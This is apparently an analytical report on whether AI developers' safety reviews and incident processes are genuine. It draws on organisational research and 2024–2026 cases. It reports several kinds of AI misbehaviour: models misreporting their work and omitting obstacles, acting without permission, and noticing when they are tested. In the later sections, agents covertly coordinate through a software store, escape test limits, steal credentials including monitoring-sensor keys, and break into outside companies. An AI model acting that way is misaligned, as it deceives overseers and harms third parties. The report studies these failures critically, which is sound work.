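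Investors did little to discourage this. In earlier work on executive pay plans, Westphal and Zajac found that share prices rose even for plans that companies never put into effect. In the buyback study, companies with more institutional shareholders bought back less stock, although this result weakened in the fuller models. Investors had money at stake and professional staff, but they apparently rewarded the announcement without checking whether companies followed through.

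The study can't show why a particular company failed to buy back its shares. A lawsuit or a price war might have used up the money, and the researchers' only answer is that such events should not be correlated with boardroom power. An unmade buyback also differs somewhat from an empty safety review, because the company skips the main step rather than carrying it out to no effect.

### The Nimrod safety case

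The loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is much closer to the AI case. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a speech to the nuclear industry that fuel leaking onto hot pipes caused the fire. It broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

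The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, the kind of document Google DeepMind requires before releasing its riskiest models. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). Haddon-Cave called the result "lamentable". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for one part of the work at more than £3 million and calls the safety case a paperwork exercise that was virtually worthless as a safety tool. A suitable assessment would have identified the risks of later modifications, including the one that let the aircraft refuel in the air.

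This is a means–ends gap with fatal results. The organisations produced the safety case, paid for expertise and had an outside adviser, but none of this uncovered the danger. Human Factors 101 adds that the work gave people a false sense of security and took resources away from managing safety, so the aircraft may have been less safe than with no safety case. A history of success also undermined the exercise, because people who are already confident that an aircraft is safe can easily come to see its safety case as something to finish instead of a search for faults.

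One disaster can't show how common such safety cases are, and anyone looking back after a crash knows which hazard the assessors should have found. But this example is strong evidence that money, documents and an independent adviser do not by themselves make a review genuine, and those are the features of an AI developer's review that outsiders can most easily see. Lord Cullen, who led an earlier inquiry into a rail crash, had said that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The British government kept using safety cases. In a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

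### Companies that carried out their policies

Formal programmes sometimes change what companies do. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals that had all adopted social responsibility policies. They matched the companies in pairs and threes by industry, size and geographic reach, with at least one company in each group that carried out its policies and one that did so only patchily. They first measured implementation using agency ratings, then checked it against company documents, 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. Seven of the 17 companies scored high on implementation.

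The reasons the companies differed depended on the pressures they faced. Where outsiders could not see inside the company, managers deliberately chose whether to comply, based on how they saw their interests. Crilly and colleagues reason that managers who see an opportunity in compliance want others to be able to verify it, so they may work closely with outsiders or seek certification. Managers who see only a burden can fake compliance because outsiders cannot easily check.

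When outsiders made incompatible demands, companies could fall short without anyone planning it. Each local unit found its own answer, and practice drifted from headquarters policy. One chemicals executive said, "we can't manage everything from the center." In these cases, the outcome depended on whether managers agreed about what outsiders were asking of them. Companies can build this agreement through shared values, strong leadership, or a clear choice of whom they serve. Novo Nordisk, for instance, names patients as its ultimate stakeholders.

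The study covers only seventeen companies, which the researchers chose because their results differed, so it is better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. But it counts against the most pessimistic reading of Meyer and Rowan, that conflicting demands almost guarantee a procedure that doesn't serve its purpose.

### The pressures on AI developers

AI developers work under most of the conditions in these studies. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a developer that pauses falls behind rivals that do not, so the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. Gallagher draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a critic of the companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton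 Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once those policies became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns, however sincere the company had been at the start.

Competition gives developers a reason to escape a commitment, but they also have a reason to keep the procedure, because customers, governments and staff still value it. They can keep the procedure without its purpose because they write their own rules and then judge whether they have met them. This lets them relax a rule, or the reading of a test result, without giving up the review.

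Outsiders are poorly placed to notice when a developer keeps a procedure but drops its purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. When a developer does give assessors confidential access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The paper calls for much more rigorous audits by independent experts, but warns that without high standards these could become a "checkbox exercise". Power has the same worry about auditing in general, and the case of the Nimrod's independent adviser is a reason to take it seriously.

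Gallagher concludes that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. Anthropic's original policy doesn't fit this well, at least at first, because the company wrote itself an unusually strict rule. But a strict rule can put the people who make a finding under pressure to avoid it, if the finding would force the company to do something ruinous.

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from the inside. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), staff generally understood that a model reaching either of two higher capability thresholds in the policy, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for AI research, would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders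 thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

Announcing that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky also expected the announcement to bring little public benefit, because the company probably could not prove that the risk was high, and others would see a pause by Anthropic alone as a false alarm. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. But he adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

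Karnofsky has a stake in this account, because he led the February 2026 rewrite of the policy and uses the pressure as an argument for it. GovAI lists the same incentive among the company's justifications for the change, so its mention is not independent support. His statement is still good evidence that people at Anthropic felt the pressure, since a company gains little by admitting it. His view that the pressure did not distort the company's judgements is harder to assess. He was in a position to know, but he was judging his own colleagues, and people do not always notice when pressure has affected them.

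Anthropic's conduct at a lower threshold gives his view some support. In May 2025 the company turned on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It accepted a real burden in doing so, and more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse turned out to be achievable, whereas the protections at the higher levels looked impossible without a pause, so this is weak evidence of how the company would have judged a model near those levels.

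Karnofsky also gives an example of the policy changing practice. He believes that without a policy much like this one, Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on filters for such requests largely because the policy called for them. Making the filters work also took engineers who ran the production systems, staff who handled customers' complaints and exemption requests, and partners who offered the models on other platforms. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. The policy gave them a publicly declared goal, and a senior officer met regularly with different departments to keep them to it. This is much like the agreement among managers that Crilly and colleagues found at companies facing conflicting demands. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked because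 the goal was ambitious but achievable, though he remains unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky describes what looks like a mild case of Bromley and Powell's means–ends gap in Anthropic's security work. The policy led the company to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from the many small, dull improvements that would protect the company more broadly. He also warns that staff who find a safety measure unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording but not its purpose.

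Gallagher and Karnofsky agree about the pressure but disagree about the remedy. Karnofsky wants companies to report risk without harsh self-imposed penalties, because this makes honesty easier. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's requirements were sound and failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. The obvious drawback of Karnofsky's remedy is that findings with no set consequence are also easier to ignore. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide much of the incentive that the threat of a pause used to provide, but admits that this may not be enough.

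### Drift without deceit

Under each of these theories, a procedure can lose its purpose without anyone lying or deciding that it should. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who keep up the formal appearance often also work hard behind the scenes to get good results. Local managers can undermine a policy by solving their own problems sensibly. A safety team can keep running a test for years after it has stopped measuring much, because the framework still requires it.

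Showing that an AI company faces all the pressures in the literature does not show that its reviews are a pretence, because a cynical company and a conscientious one would face the same competition and would both write their own rules. Crilly and colleagues distinguish faking, which managers chose deliberately when outsiders could see little of what happened inside the company, from muddling through, in which companies drifted when outsiders wanted different things from them. Outsiders cannot use this distinction to sort AI companies, because both conditions are present. They see little of what happens inside an AI developer, and investors, customers, governments and safety advocates want different things from it.

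Westphal and Zajac come closer to showing a motive, since buybacks fell short of announced plans more often where powerful executives stood to gain. But this doesn't prove intent, because their data don't record what any executive meant to do when announcing a plan.

Even when nobody planned the gap between what an organisation says and what it does, people can learn from it. Companies in the buyback study that had earlier adopted executive pay plans without carrying them out later bought back fewer of the shares they had announced. Westphal and Zajac think the leaders of these companies had learned from experience that an announcement could bring the benefits by itself.

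## Release reviews that do not affect the release

Between 2024 and 2026, employees and outside critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models after safety reviews that had little bearing on the decision. The public evidence does not meet all four conditions of performative compliance in any of these cases. It usually shows that the company carried out the review and took credit for it, but not that a worse result would have left the release unchanged. Only one case has good evidence that the result could not have affected the release, and it fails a different condition because the company published the bad score itself.

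### A launch date that comes before the tests

A company can weaken a review without changing its content by fixing the launch date and giving the testers whatever time is left. Automated tests reveal some dangerous abilities within hours, but others appear only after experts have spent weeks finding the right prompts and tools. A short review will miss these, which makes the model more likely to pass without making it any safer.

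OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, is the best-known example. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. The team had about a week for the tests, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that they had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to work.

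OpenAI carried out the visible steps and took credit for them in its launch announcement, which said that GPT-4o scored no higher than Medium in any risk category. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model at Medium but not at High. The system card, published in August, rated GPT-4o just inside Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. These scores allowed the release, so the case does not show what managers would have done with a High score.

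The party invitations show what managers expected, but by the standard in *Metcalf v. Daley* an expectation is only a preference, and OpenAI could easily have cancelled a party. It also held back GPT-4o's new voice features for further safety work, so safety concerns could still affect what it released. There is no evidence in this case that the release decision was already final, and therefore none that anyone in charge knew it was. The rush did make passing the review less informative, because a team with one week cannot rule out much.

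OpenAI has moved a launch date to allow more testing. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company indefinitely postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Chief executive Sam Altman stressed that nobody can retract a model's weights after release. OpenAI released the model that August. The delay is good evidence that this date was not fixed, but because the model passed, it is little evidence of how OpenAI would have handled a bad result. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason for care, since it can withdraw or restrict an ordinary model after launch.

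Complaints about the pace have continued. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), he also wrote that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices. That sounds more like a review process that is overstretched than one that is faked. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

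### An earlier model's results

Developers update their models often, and repeating a full review for every small change would be wasteful. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". But a developer could treat a large change as a small one and cite the old results as evidence for the safety of a model that nobody has reviewed.

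Gallagher alleges that Google did this on February 12, 2026, when it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length about hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson who was asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

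Google's first answer is not convincing, because its commitment depends on how much performance has improved, not on whether the underlying model is new. A jump of more than fifty points is hard to call immaterial. Some of the gain may well come from giving the model more time to think, since the comparison is with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro and not with the previous version of Deep Think. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, so the gain does not show that Deep Think had become better at anything dangerous, but a new evaluation is meant to check for that.

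The second answer is better. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, the remaining complaint is mostly that it did not publish them. The replies Gallagher quotes do not cover which risks the additional tests addressed, when Google ran them, or who saw the results before the launch.

The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, Google's name for a system card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. If so, users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. Google's first answer would then have been false, which is serious but different from performative compliance. It would also be more likely that Google had tested the new model by February 12, because a card published seven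 days later must have drawn on earlier work.

Google took credit for its evaluations, both old and new. Whether it carried out the review steps depends on the tests it mentioned later. There is no public evidence that the launch would have gone ahead despite a bad result, or that any manager knew it would or did not care.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. It documented the model in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so it too relied on an earlier review. But the addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations, alignment and other subjects, so readers do not have to use the older model's results instead.

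### A limit that the developer says does not apply

A developer can also run a test, get a bad result, and then decide the rule does not cover the model. Some exemptions are reasonable, because a limit for a general chatbot may not suit a narrow tool. But it matters whether the developer wrote the exemption into its framework before the test or announced it only after the result.

The clearest example comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to Gallagher, the source for the dates and scores here, xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. It barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether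 it contradicts itself. One week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%.

xAI's reply was that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this. MASK measures what a model says under pressure, and a programmer may care more about whether the code works. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. A coding agent also reports on its own work, and one that lies about which tests it ran can do real damage. The rule, as Gallagher describes it, had no exception for coding models. An exception that a company announces one week later, for a model that has missed the limit by almost 22 points, deserves little trust.

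This case has the best evidence of a closed decision. A result well past xAI's own limit did not stop the release, and xAI's defence implies that no MASK score could have stopped it, because the limit did not apply. This is true only of MASK, and xAI might still have held the model back over a bad result on another test, such as one for help with biological weapons. It is reasonable to infer that someone in charge knew, since somebody had to approve the exemption.

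xAI gained no undeserved credit for this result. It reported the 71.9% in the model's card, so anyone could compare it with the limit in the framework. A company that wanted people to believe its model had passed would hardly have published the figure. xAI may have gained some general credit from having a framework, but it did not present this result as a success. The release looks more like an open breach of the rule or, if the exemption was sincere, a dispute about what the rule covered.

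OpenAI has made similar arguments. In February 2026, it interpreted its framework's safeguards against misalignment as not applying to GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) describes an earlier case. OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 models in April 2025 and said they outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics may fairly object that a model can be risky without being the company's most capable. This may be creative compliance, depending on how OpenAI defines a frontier model, but it lacked the visible step that a sham needs, because OpenAI openly declined to publish a safety report and so did not use one to claim credit.

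### A score just inside the limit

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on MASK. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but also puts it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. An honesty rate of 49% would mean that it lied 51% of the time and failed.

A narrow pass is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since honest reviews produce them too. xAI may have trained the model to lie less until it met the limit, in which case the rule did some good. It may have trained the model on material so close to the test that the score improved without any change in behaviour. It may have run the test several times and reported the best result, or the score may have fallen close to the limit by chance. A single score is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and even a series of close passes would need careful statistical analysis.

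The Grok Code Fast 1 release gives some reason to doubt that xAI would have held Grok 4.1 back if it had scored 51%. But xAI said it exempted the earlier model because it was for coding, and it could not easily have said the same about a general assistant. With Grok 4.1, xAI ran the test and could claim to have met its own rule. Evidence is missing on the other two conditions, which are whether a failing score would have stopped the release and whether anyone in charge knew that it would not.

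Neither release is a complete case on its own, and the two should not be combined into one, because different people may have made the decisions for different reasons. There is evidence that the decision to release Grok Code Fast 1 did not depend on the MASK result, but xAI did not claim that the model passed. xAI could claim a pass for Grok 4.1, but there is no direct evidence that it would have released the model regardless of the result.

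The limit itself is easier to criticise, because it permits a model to lie in nearly half of the test's cases. MASK deliberately pressures models to lie, so a score of 49% does not mean that Grok 4.1 lies in half of ordinary conversations, but the limit still requires very little honesty. A developer can enforce it faithfully and still release a model that many people would consider unsafe.

### Advice that leaves no record

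Leaders may disregard reviewers' advice even when the review is good and the advice is clear. This is not necessarily wrong, since they may have good reasons, and OpenAI's framework expressly allows it. But without a record of the advice and the leaders' reasons, nobody can later tell whether they weighed the findings or never intended to. Evidence for two of the four conditions, a closed decision and knowledge of it, is then lost. This protects companies that held the review cynically, and it also prevents honest companies from defending themselves.

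The closest thing to a public case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In May, the company wrote that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the other results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let such concerns block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

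By OpenAI's account, this was a mistake rather than a sham, because the people who decided to release the update had considered the testers' doubts and had real evidence in its favor. The case is still useful because the public learned of those doubts only after the update had visibly failed. If users had not complained, the doubts would probably have stayed inside the company. OpenAI's commitment to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions helps with this problem only for people who can see the documents.

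### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and not reliable enough to release safely.

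One problem was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain added that the company wants its model development to be safe both internally and when it releases a model to users.

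OpenAI's cancellation is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a review could change a release. The company had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, and the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news came one day before the company's annual developer conference. That was an awkward time to lose a new product. OpenAI also cancelled the release outright, which is much harder to dismiss as a gesture than a short delay or a new paragraph in a system card. For this model and these findings, the release decision was still open, so the review was not performative.

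The decision also fits what OpenAI had said beforehand. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that models with Astra's cyber abilities need a very high standard of alignment, because they could cause harm without a malicious user. It also wrote that developers need to be willing to slow down when protections are not sufficient. Four weeks later, OpenAI had a model that fell short on alignment and did not release it.

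OpenAI might have cancelled for other reasons, which limits what the case shows about other releases. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel. Cancelling was also cheaper than it would have been for a flagship, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. After a summer of reports about AI agents that broke out of their test environments, another incident would have been very embarrassing. A problem that customers would never notice, such as slightly better help with a biological weapon, would be a harder test of the company's willingness to stop a release.

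It is also unclear what "the bar" was. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for deception. Jain's explanation compares the model with its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI judged it at least partly by whether it was worse.

By that measure, the next release is puzzling. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the card, as reviewed by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely than it to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released both models even though this problem resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was also compared with GPT-6 Astra.

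There are innocent explanations. The new fault may be much milder, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have avoided the problem of acting without permission. OpenAI also disclosed the fault in the card's highlights, which would be unlikely if it were trying to hide a lowered standard. But the company may also have been less willing to cancel a second release in two months. Only a comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra's scores with its successor's could show which explanation is right.

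OpenAI's tests seem to have changed over the same period. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published on September 3, had one test about coding and one about a broken search tool in its section on deceiving users. By October 7, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models, included a test called "Blocker Deception", which also appears in the GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI may have planned this test earlier, but the name and timing suggest that it added the test for a problem it had recently found. If so, the finding changed later reviews as well as one release.

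The GPT-6.2 card describes another finding that led to a product change. OpenAI saw that the models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly but is much less satisfied with the alignment results. He considers GPT-6 Astra fairly misaligned, so he is not reassured that its successors score about the same. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a review may approve the model even though the people leading the review would have acted on accurate results.

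### The paused training run

In August 2026, OpenAI also stopped some of its training. It announced this on August 18, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, so a pause could have been expensive for OpenAI.

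"Pause" refers to several decisions. OpenAI says the two-week halt after the Hugging Face break-in included some of Astra's own training. The company held back larger runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. By September 1, OpenAI had restarted the large run it had paused but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

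The pause is weaker evidence about release reviews than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause followed a break-in that had already harmed another company, and almost any management would respond to that. A release review has to influence leaders before anything has gone wrong, based on test results that they could explain away. The pause also concerned how OpenAI trained its models, not whether it released one.

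Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for tying the restart to new safety and security requirements for its training environments instead of waiting until attention had moved on. It also introduced what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before anyone in the company can use a model like Astra. If the evaluation works as its name suggests, a bad result automatically stops internal use unless leaders deliberately override it. The weakness is that OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged when it had met them.

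Anthropic's refusal to slow down is not evidence that its release reviews are a sham, because a company would refuse whether it had reviewed its safeguards and found them adequate or had never seriously considered stopping.

### What the 2026 decisions imply about earlier reviews

Gallagher, writing before the cancellation, argued that developers seem to set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can cancel a release despite competition, but it answers Gallagher's narrower point about written commitments less directly. OpenAI does not appear to have cancelled the release because a published threshold required it to. Its leaders used their own judgement and could also have chosen to release the model.

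The cancellation cannot settle what happened with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI was then using a different framework and testing for different dangers, and its leaders had not yet seen their models break into another company. The 2026 decision makes it somewhat more believable that earlier approvals were genuine, because it shows that the company can refuse a release. But it is equally consistent with reviews having gained real influence only after that summer's events. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, so there are few earlier refusals to compare it with.

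OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest a more ordinary problem with some earlier reviews. OpenAI built the decoy test after it had released Sol, so the review before that release could not have used it. Sol failed the test in most runs without production safeguards. OpenAI concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but even if that is right, the review had missed a strong tendency in the model itself. Nothing suggests that anyone in charge knew of the gap and left it open, so the problem was that OpenAI had not looked for the right thing, and even leaders willing to stop a release would have approved Sol.

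## Incident processes that do not lead to warning or repair

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of an AI developer's incident process under strain, largely because OpenAI published an account of what its staff had noticed and when. Staff saw warning signs at least three times before the break-in, and each time the tests continued or soon restarted. The evidence so far suggests that parts of the process worked, but not together. It does not show that OpenAI ran the process only for appearances. California has since sued the company, and some of its allegations would make the case look much worse if the state proves them.

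### What an empty step looks like

Any step of an incident process can be empty, but each also has an honest failure that looks much the same from outside.

| Step | Empty version | Honest failure that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software logs alerts that nobody reads | Staff receive more alerts than they can read |
| Triage | Staff rate the event as minor to avoid a duty to report it or stop work | Staff lack a fact that would have raised the rating |
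| Containment | The team removes what it can see and restarts on schedule | The team believes it has found the whole problem |
| Notification | The developer tells victims only after outsiders have found out | The developer first learns of the harm from outsiders |
| Investigation | Managers limit the inquiry to facts that are already known | Managers start with a narrow inquiry and plan a wider one |
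| Correction | The developer announces fixes and never completes them | The fixes take longer than the developer expected |

A low severity rating takes little effort to assign and can make the rest of the incident process ineffective. Once staff rate an event minor, nobody has to report it, pause anything or look for the cause, and every later document can still be accurate.

Corrections are also easy to leave too vague to check. Nobody can tell whether a promise to "strengthen monitoring" has succeeded or failed. If a correction has an owner, a deadline and a test, people can see if it fails. The decoy test OpenAI later ran on Astra was useful because the model could have failed it.

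### Warnings before the break-in

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using an internal software store as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI disclosed this in a technical report on August 26, which is the main source for what the company knew before the break-in.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network using the software store. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

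Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In June, someone read and investigated the alert and got the facts largely right, so the failure was in triage rather than detection. Staff may have been slow to worry because the test was meant to make models hack, so they expected aggressive behaviour.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the software store and crashed it. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline within hours and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This was a real warning because JFrog could act on it before other attackers found the flaw.

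OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the repair had wiped the message board only as a side effect. The agents had rebuilt it by that afternoon.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although a team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. The leaders treated the incident as a software flaw, fixed the flaw, and restarted the tests. That was sensible given what they thought the problem was, but they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off if they had known that agents had been cooperating and getting around their limits for weeks.

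OpenAI acted on some findings, taking the software store offline after an administrator-level compromise was discovered. But the most important finding did not reach the people who decided on the restart. This is a serious fault in the process, though it would be performative compliance only if someone in charge knew that such warnings were not getting through, or did not care whether they did, while OpenAI took credit for its safeguards.

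There is some second-hand evidence on that question. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states quoted a Reuters report in an August 3 letter to Sam Altman. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices had told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Reuters also reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If managers knew this and still publicly relied on the monitoring, the innocent explanation would be weaker.

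The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any complaints or recommendations from staff about extra safeguards for testing. Those records could show whether a warning had reached someone with the power to stop the tests. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it showed that it could run one safely.

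### Detection and disclosure

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI, and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

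The people who sent that inquiry apparently did not yet suspect their own agents. The inquiry also shows that information was moving poorly inside the company. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI's responders had found agents taking over an internal system. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, but someone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check.

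On July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the software store's credentials. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The two companies compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

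OpenAI then quickly told Hugging Face, that same day, and the public, on July 21. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI realized it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the FBI. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's own alert started its investigation, but Hugging Face had discovered the break-in first, and evidence from Hugging Face helped OpenAI identify the victim.

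The notice came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack. The delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, so there is no sign that it withheld this particular finding. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, which also counts against the idea that OpenAI tried to keep information from Hugging Face.

OpenAI continued its containment work after the publicity. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another version from the same family after finding it still running with little traffic. A team that only wanted to look busy would probably not have kept searching, though the late discovery shows that the first shutdown was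 incomplete.

### What came out later

The July 21 notice described the test environment as "highly isolated". It did not mention that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure earlier that month, although responders had opened a security incident over this 16 days before the notice. The omission made the break-in look more sudden than it was, but OpenAI may have been acting out of caution, since it called its findings preliminary and promised a fuller report.

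More details came out in stages. On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners. The same day, a senior executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had hacked a customer's assets there (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). OpenAI's update had only seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026), while Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time.

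OpenAI described the July outage and the agents' earlier cooperation in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not publish a blog post or written report with the talk. The technical report three weeks later added the most damaging facts, that staff had seen the behaviour in May and let a test continue in June.

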